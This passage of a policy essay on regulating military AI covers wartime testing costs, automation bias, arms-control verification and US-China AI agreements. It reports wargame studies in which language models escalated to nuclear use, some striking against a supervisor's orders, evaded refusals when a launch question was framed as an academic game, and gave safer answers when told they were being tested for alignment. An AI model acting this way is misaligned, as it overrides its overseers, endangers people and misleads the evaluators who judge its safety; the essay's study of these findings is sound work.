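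Delay does far more harm in wartime. In October 2025, Russia was sending about 170 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities each day. If better interceptor software would have stopped another 2% of them, a 90-day test would have let about 300 more through. An army at peace loses nothing from the same test unless a war starts before the software is ready.

The strategy requires officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for missions, but it doesn't expressly require them to measure error rates. Officials may therefore estimate the benefit and the delay well but the harm poorly.

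### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to test how language models would behave in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries. They played three scenarios ten times each, and the countries could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 follow-up with 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The models in both studies are now old.

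*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president after a US carrier group met a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same scenario 80 times. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

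All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. A more basic fault was that the models made much the same choices when simulating teams of pacifists as when simulating teams of "aggressive sociopaths", so a planner could learn little from them about how a particular opponent would react.

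In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the game's random accidents turned into all-out war.

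GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. When it had a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in every game, and won six out of eight. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought it safe. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change.

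Escalation didn't intimidate opponents much either. The other side backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear signal, threat or strike. An officer who followed such advice might start a bigger war and gain nothing. But the opponents were also language models, and a frightened human leader might have reacted differently.

### Different games, different results

Some of this escalation may come from the design of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two AI-led nuclear powers, Red and Blue. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The AI players avoided war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. Unlike Payne, League and Dawson also let players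 write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They ran each version only a few times and can't say which difference mattered. Even if the instruction to win caused all the escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because a real government in a crisis would probably tell its AI what it wanted to achieve.

The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

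The models' inconsistency is probably a bigger problem for an army. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once would not see this inconsistency, but asking five times would reveal it in a minute or so, so repetition is a safeguard that causes little delay.

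Details that should be irrelevant can also change a model's advice. Touchent (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026) gave nine models the same decision and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the question was framed as a move in an academic game, so their refusals are a weak safeguard. In an informal test of newer models, Fitoussi (*I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, 2026) asked whether to kill 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of one's own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered yes in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern, and the test deserves little weight because it relies on one blogger's scenario.

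Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When the prompt opened with a statement that the model was being "tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. An army that tested its models this way would deploy them later and could still misjudge how safe they are.

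### From games to real crises

None of these experiments shows what would happen in a real crisis. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. A model in that role would have its own instructions and perhaps access to secret documents, and officers could ignore its advice.

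Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would fight. They aren't surprised that the models escalate. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and to deter adversaries, governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on this work and these statements learns the exaggeration too.

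Running more games won't fix this. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. They also found that in their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This suggests that a model may advise poorly in a crisis without historical precedent.

The games show fairly well that a model's advice can change a lot with its instructions, the deadline and the language used. This is a good reason to test an advisory system in the form in which officers will use it. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) calls for an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose, before any wargame with language models informs military planning. A training exercise needs less assurance. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), human players representing NATO countries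 faced an AI-run Russia, which proved a sustained and effective opponent. An absurd move by the AI would only have wasted some of the players' time.

### Will the officer catch the mistake?

Unreliable advice does less harm if the recipient can tell when it's wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

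People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it showed automation bias, the tendency to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If training has the same effect, a short introduction to a new tool could make soldiers more likely to over-trust it than no introduction would.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

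If software had misidentified 5% of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, 650 targets would have been wrong. Reviewers who approved 8% of those would have let through about 50 mistaken strikes, and reviewers who approved 18% nearly 120. The 5% is invented, and reviewing a target file is not much like recognising a wing. But training happens mostly before a war, so it could prevent dozens of mistakes without slowing down the fighting.

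Training may not explain the difference, since West Point selects its students and the two groups took part three years apart. The cadets also hadn't served as officers yet. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Experiments on experienced officers are scarce, and Kahn and colleagues call for more. Unlike in real targeting, participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice. An officer who starts from a ranked list drawn up by software may find it harder to disagree.

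Too little trust can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification. In the experiment, both cadets and civilians reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust because, judging by the number of rounds analysed, it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice.

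The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. So test results remain useful after a system enters service, because they help a trained operator judge when to trust its advice.

### Fewer testers, longer queues

The Pentagon has been cutting the independent office that oversees its weapons tests. The Government Accountability Office found that, because of staff cuts, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they worked and survived (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The Pentagon has also stopped publishing the testing office's reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).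 It says the cuts will save money, but critics expect expensive mistakes. Another office, which has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Trials reveal serious faults. Reuters reported that in a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another crashed into it. A navy would much rather discover such faults in a test than during combat in the Taiwan Strait.

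The rarer the fault testers are looking for, the longer the test takes. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 100 attempts, they need about 300 attempts without an error. For less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Software that labels vehicles in recorded video could process 3,000 clips in a day, so testing it need not conflict with the Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release. For a missile that costs $1 million, 300 live shots would cost $300 million, so testers have to rely on simulations and a few real launches.

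Fewer testers can also mean longer delays. If 12 systems each need a team for two months, six teams can test them all in four months, but two teams need a year. When commanders complain about slow testing, the cause may be a shortage of staff, and repealing the testing requirement would leave the systems' faults in place.

Supporters of faster deployment can fairly reply that officials have a bias towards caution. An official may lose their career for approving a weapon that later kills civilians, but will probably never hear about the soldiers who died because a weapon was held back. A testing rule could correct for this by setting a deadline, after which a senior official must either approve the weapon or explain in writing why not.

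### Reliability rules and prohibitions

Whether a rule must reduce capability depends largely on whether a system can satisfy it by working well. A system can meet the standard set by a reliability rule, but a prohibition forbids a use however well the system performs.

| Rule | Type | Cost at first | Effect once the system is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a weapon against an enemy who adapts | Reliability | Weeks or months of delay | The army may use it, with fewer faults |
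| Ask an advisory model several times and show any disagreement | Reliability | A minute or so per question | Almost no cost |
| Train operators to recognise the software's typical mistakes | Reliability | Training time | Fewer mistakes and less needless distrust |
| Keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Prohibition | Little, if leaders have time to decide | The use stays forbidden, even if it would strengthen deterrence |
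| Forbid weapons that choose people as targets | Prohibition | Little where software still confuses soldiers and civilians | The use stays forbidden, even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers |

A good reliability rule can increase capability. Pilots will stay away from an air-defence battery that sometimes shoots at friendly jets, and allies may refuse to connect their radars to it. Even a selfish army would want to fix such a battery. In terms of the two games described earlier, a rule requiring the fix makes an army better off whatever its rival does.

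A badly written reliability rule can amount to a ban. If a law demanded zero mistakes, no system would pass. Suppose a tired crew misidentifies 5% of targets and new software misidentifies 2%. A zero-error rule would keep the crew in charge and cause more deaths. A more sensible rule would require the software to do at least as well as whatever it replaces, in the conditions where the army will use it.

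A prohibition puts armed forces at a disadvantage whenever the forbidden system would have been the best one for the job. Even the ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons may do so. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, since an enemy may find a threat more credible if no leader can back out at the last moment. The size of the disadvantage depends on the country. Horowitz (2026) expects states to be less likely to integrate AI dangerously if they are confident that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States has submarines that can do this, so it would give up little. A state with a few vulnerable missiles might feel that it was giving up a lot, though it would also avoid the risk that a software fault starts a nuclear war.

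A legislature needs to be clear about why it forbids a military use of AI. If it objects to autonomous attacks because today's software is inaccurate, it can set an accuracy standard and allow weapons that meet it. If it thinks that no machine should choose whom to kill, better software won't remove the objection, and the legislature has to accept that the ban may one day make its army weaker.

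## Which binding rules could survive the rivalry between states?

A weapons ban puts an army at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals give up the same weapon. Much of the case against binding restrictions therefore depends on whether rivals would accept a rule and keep to it.

Lamberth and Scharre try to explain why some arms agreements last and others collapse. Part of their answer is that whether states want a limit at all depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible people think it is. Bullets that leave glass in the body, where X-rays can't find it, cause extra suffering without giving an army any special advantage, so a ban on them is easy to accept. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet most governments have renounced gas while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, because nuclear weapons are so much more valuable.

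The rest of their answer is about whether states can keep to a limit they do want. States need to agree on exactly what the limit forbids. Before the First World War, European powers outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, and at Ypres Germany released chlorine from canisters. Governments also need enough control over their own forces to avoid breaking the rule by accident. Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. Each state must also be able to check that the others are complying. Agreements are easier to reach when only two states need to sign, as was the case for many in the Cold War.

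Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This is a problem for military AI, because the rules that reduce capability least tend to have exceptions, such as a requirement for human approval that exempts a warship's missile defences.

On one view, an agreement's success depends little on whether it is legally binding. States broke the binding ban on gas, while some informal limits have held. States comply mostly because they fear that others will respond in kind. Comparing binding and informal agreements this way isn't entirely fair, since governments may choose treaties for the harder problems. A binding rule still matters within a country, because a defence secretary can't rewrite it alone.

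### Three candidate rules

A rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons does well on most of these tests. Only nine states have such weapons, and those with submarines that could survive a first strike gain little from automatic launch. Governments also tightly control their nuclear forces, so they are unlikely to break the rule by accident. The wording is clear for typical cases but less so for borderline ones. If a president has six minutes to decide and an AI system recommends launching, a person formally decides, but the recommendation may in practice have determined the outcome. Other states could hardly check compliance, because outsiders cannot observe how a nuclear command system works. But the rule can survive without much checking, since a rival that broke it would mostly increase its own risk of an accidental war.

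A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack people, is much more fragile. Many people find such weapons repellent, and few if any armies depend on them yet, but their military value could grow quickly. They are also hard to define. A drone that hunts trucks will kill the drivers, and it may mistake a group of soldiers for a vehicle. One possible model is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which Lamberth and Scharre consider a success. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on their power. A similar rule could forbid weapons designed to find and attack people. It would depend heavily on what the designers admitted, since the same drone could carry software for attacking people or software for attacking vehicles. Dozens of states can make small drones, and armed groups can buy them.

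Limits on frontier training, such as a ceiling on how much computing a developer may use to train one model, are almost the reverse of the nuclear rule. They would be comparatively easy to check, because the largest models need enormous numbers of chips. Few countries would have to join at first, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. The difficulty is that both governments value these models for their economies as well as their armed forces. A ceiling is also a clear number, but it becomes outdated as training methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the computing needed to train frontier models fell at that rate, a model that takes 16,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years, and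 far more organisations could train one in secret.

The rule that is hardest to check least needs checking. States have more reason to resist the rule that is easiest to check, because it covers the technology they most want. The ban on anti-personnel weapons is in a worse position than either, because cheating would be easy and could bring a real advantage on the battlefield.

### What governments have agreed so far

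The United States and China have made the most progress on the nuclear rule. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement without inspections or penalties. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* notes that little further cooperation followed at the time.

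When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted these efforts to build institutions among the summit's "profound yet less eye-catching achievements". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September, after three days of talks in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could be valuable even without limits on weapons. If a fault caused an American autonomous boat to ram a Chinese patrol ship, an American officer could quickly explain that it wasn't an attack, although the Chinese side would still have to believe the explanation.

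Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and most of what is public about their understanding on military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it in at least two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the broader version could rule out the automatic mode that protects a warship from missiles. The narrower one would allow a swarm to choose all its own targets as long as a general had ordered the operation, which is already normal military practice.

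The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but the article doesn't mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two leaders may be able to settle the wording when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

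Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. That is believable for a promise this loose, but it would be harder to believe for a limit on frontier training. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

States discuss autonomous weapons in a dedicated forum in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that also bans blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the final text does not settle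 whether the rules will be binding. One diplomat from a country that wanted a new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The treaty's procedure helps explain the result. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to move the talks elsewhere. Supporters of the bans on mines and cluster munitions did that and got clear treaties, but Russia, China and the United States did not join. Staying in Geneva keeps those three countries in the talks but lets each of them weaken the text.

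Votes at the UN General Assembly show that most governments support some kind of rule on autonomous weapons. The Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with China abstaining, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both and Russia against both. In November 2025, 156 states backed a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia among the five opponents. The number of supporters barely changed, but the loss of a leading military power matters more than the small drop in votes.

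A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has also lost support among the largest powers. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed the closing statement. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

None of these understandings, resolutions and declarations is legally binding. The Geneva decision commits its members to negotiate but not to limit any weapons. States must still obey the existing law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon.

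### How could one state check another's AI?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor several missile treaties largely with their own satellites and other intelligence. A missile needs a factory, a launcher and a crew, and building another takes a long time. Software needs none of these and can be copied quickly. Two drones may look identical even though only one waits for a person's approval before attacking. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong with the code, the army could install a different version after they left.

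Inspections can also give away secrets. If Chinese inspectors could read the software that steers an American interceptor, they might learn how to dodge it. Lamberth and Scharre hope that engineers will eventually find ways to test how a program behaves without revealing the program itself. To deal with updates made after an inspection, they suggest devices that alert inspectors whenever the software changes and chips with the permitted code built in permanently. But if an army fixed an ordinary bug on the eve of a crisis, the alert could make it appear to be preparing a forbidden attack mode.

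States can partly avoid the problem by limiting something they can see. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because it was easier to count missiles than to look inside them. The equivalent for anti-personnel swarms would be a ban on all small armed drones, including ones a pilot steers. This would be far easier to check, but Ukraine would refuse because it would have to give up one of its most useful weapons to prevent a different one.

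| What inspectors would check | What it could reveal | How a state could cheat | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who has enough computing to train a large model | Smuggling, shell companies, home-made chips | Partly in use through export controls, with large leaks |
| Data centres | Large sites, from their buildings and electricity use | Several smaller sites, or a military job in a civilian centre | Satellites can find large sites but can't show what they compute |
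| Training runs | Whether a developer stayed below an agreed ceiling | Training elsewhere, or a false record | Experimental, and no arms treaty relies on it |
| Logs from weapons | Whether a person approved each target | Editing or withholding logs | Practical inside one army, untried between rivals |
| Exercises and patrols | How a system behaves in front of others | Different software in wartime | Observers at exercises are an old practice, but not as a test of AI |

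To check a training run, inspectors could require the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data and chips it used. They could then repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether they got the same result. That would make it hard to disguise a large run as a small one, but it wouldn't reveal a run in a data centre the inspectors had never heard of, so they would also need records of who owns the chips. Smugglers already get chips into China despite existing controls. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a limit on computing can still work despite some evasion, because a cheat must gather a very large number of chips in one effort.

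Checks on chips become much less effective once a developer has trained a model, because people can copy it. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model in 2023, but somebody leaked it on an internet forum. An agreement that took effect in 2027 could slow the development of new models but could not remove the open models already on Chinese military networks.

Weapon logs are a more modest tool. The Senate's June draft would make American systems record how they selected their targets. A state could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of such logs each day without revealing their contents. If a strike later caused a dispute, the state could release the relevant log, and others could confirm that nobody had altered it after the fingerprint was published. However, the state could have falsified the log before making the fingerprint, and few armies would give a rival such a detailed account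 of how they fight.

Rules about behaviour in public are the easiest to check. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, modelled on the 1972 deal between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea. Each navy could use whatever software it liked, provided its ships kept their distance and gave clear warnings. Such a rule would reduce the danger of an accidental clash in peacetime, but it would do very little to limit what the ships can do in a war.

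### Laws that cost less to adopt first

Without waiting for a treaty, a legislature can write a law that takes less capability from its own military while rivals remain unrestricted. Each way of doing this weakens the law in some other respect.

One option is a duty that takes effect only when named rivals adopt an equivalent one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a rival gets 4 if it stays free while the other state restricts itself, 3 if both restrict themselves and 1 if neither does. If the other state passes an ordinary law, the rival can get 4 by staying free. If the law is conditional, the rival can get 4 only by cheating. An honest rival therefore has to choose between 3 and 1, so it should join.

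It could still join on paper and cheat. Suppose *q* is the chance that the first state catches the cheating in time, drops its own restriction and leaves both sides with 1. The rival can then expect

4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*

which is less than the 3 it gets from honest compliance once *q* is above one third. Mediocre verification is enough in this example. But if secret cheating could win a war and was worth 10 instead of 4, *q* would have to be above 78%. That is one reason why a conditional law would suit an ordinary weapon better than the most advanced AI.

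Conditional laws may never take effect, because two cautious states could each pass one and then wait for the other. Someone must also decide whether the rival's rule is equivalent, which invites dispute. China could adopt its own narrow definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon and declare the condition met without giving up any drones. A state could instead pass a law that applies at once but lapses if a rival breaks the rule. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain, France and the Soviet Union attached a similar reservation to the 1925 ban on gas. This version brings the restriction into force, but it leaves the state somewhat exposed between a rival's breach and its discovery.

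A narrow ban limits the loss by forbidding only what the army can most easily do without. Congress could, for instance, forbid weapons that search for individual people and leave terminal guidance and missile defence alone. But engineers design around narrow bans, as the German army did with its canisters at Ypres. If the law forbids searching for people, a weapon that searches for rifles or radios will find much the same people. A narrow ban may also lead the public to think legislators have solved a problem when they have forbidden only its least attractive version.

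Emergency waivers let an army respond to a threat the legislature didn't foresee. They also make it easier to pass a strict rule, because nobody has to prove in advance that it will suit every war. But a broad waiver can make the rule meaningless. The war against Iran, for example, could have counted as the "urgent military need" that justifies a waiver under Directive 3000.09 on any day since February. Reporting waivers to Congress helps only if members read the notices and are willing to object during a war. A tighter law could limit each waiver to one named weapon and 90 days, and require a vote to extend it. But the tighter the waiver, the greater the risk that soldiers will lack a weapon they need while politicians argue.

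Reliability standards are the easiest rules for a state to adopt alone, since an army that finds faults early may end up stronger whatever its rival does. But they are a poor basis for mutual restraint, because an American general can't tell whether China tests its targeting software properly, and China has no reason to publish its error rates. The standards also depend on honest tests, and a defence ministry that wants a weapon quickly can choose easy test conditions.

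Finally, allies can adopt a rule together. This spares them the problem Lithuania had with cluster munitions. It also gives suppliers a reason to comply, because a firm may ignore Denmark's requirements but not those of most of Europe. However, a joint rule does not restrain the enemy, and allies face different dangers. Portugal can accept a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons much more easily than Estonia can. If the group needs unanimity, its most reluctant member sets the terms, and judging by recent behavior, this would often be the United States. Allies can also leave a rule together, as Poland and the Baltic states did with the mine ban.

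### If a rival signs and cheats

Sceptics of arms control think these designs miss the main danger, which is that a rival will sign in bad faith. A rival that never intends to comply loses nothing by joining and gains if others disarm. The sceptics' best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, and AI should be easier to hide than anthrax factories. They could also cite Lamberth and Scharre, who say that democratic institutions can create some "stickiness", so that a democracy may keep to a treaty for a while after its opponent has broken it. Though admirable in some ways, this delay would give a cheat an advantage.

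This case is strong against any rule that is safe only if everyone obeys it, but much weaker against rules that a state would want even if it knew its rival was cheating. If China secretly allowed software to launch its missiles, the United States would have good reason to worry, but it wouldn't become safer by letting its own software do the same. The United States kept its ban on biological weapons after learning that the Soviet Union had secretly continued to make them. Similar reasoning applies to a requirement to test air-defence software against decoys, because Russian cheating wouldn't make untested American software any more accurate.

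A sceptic would be partly right to say that a state should adopt such rules by itself and has little need to negotiate them. An agreement can still help if it persuades the rival to comply some of the time, or if it gives both sides a shared definition and a way to raise complaints. Lamberth and Scharre argue that even partly successful agreements can improve stability and spare civilians. But a government shouldn't count on these benefits when it decides how many weapons to give up.

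Where rules do depend on the rival's compliance, their survival depends mainly on whether a state would discover cheating in time to recover. In Gan's model, a leader in AI development that stopped with a six-month lead had about twelve months before its follower drew level. Suppose it would take six months to repeal the limit and restart work. The leader would have two months to spare if inspectors found a secret training programme after four months, but would be three months too late if they took nine. A clause that automatically suspended the limit once inspectors confirmed a breach could save much of the time needed for repeal, so the same limit could be safe with slower inspectors. It would also give anyone who wanted to end the limit a strong motive to claim a breach, even if none had occurred.
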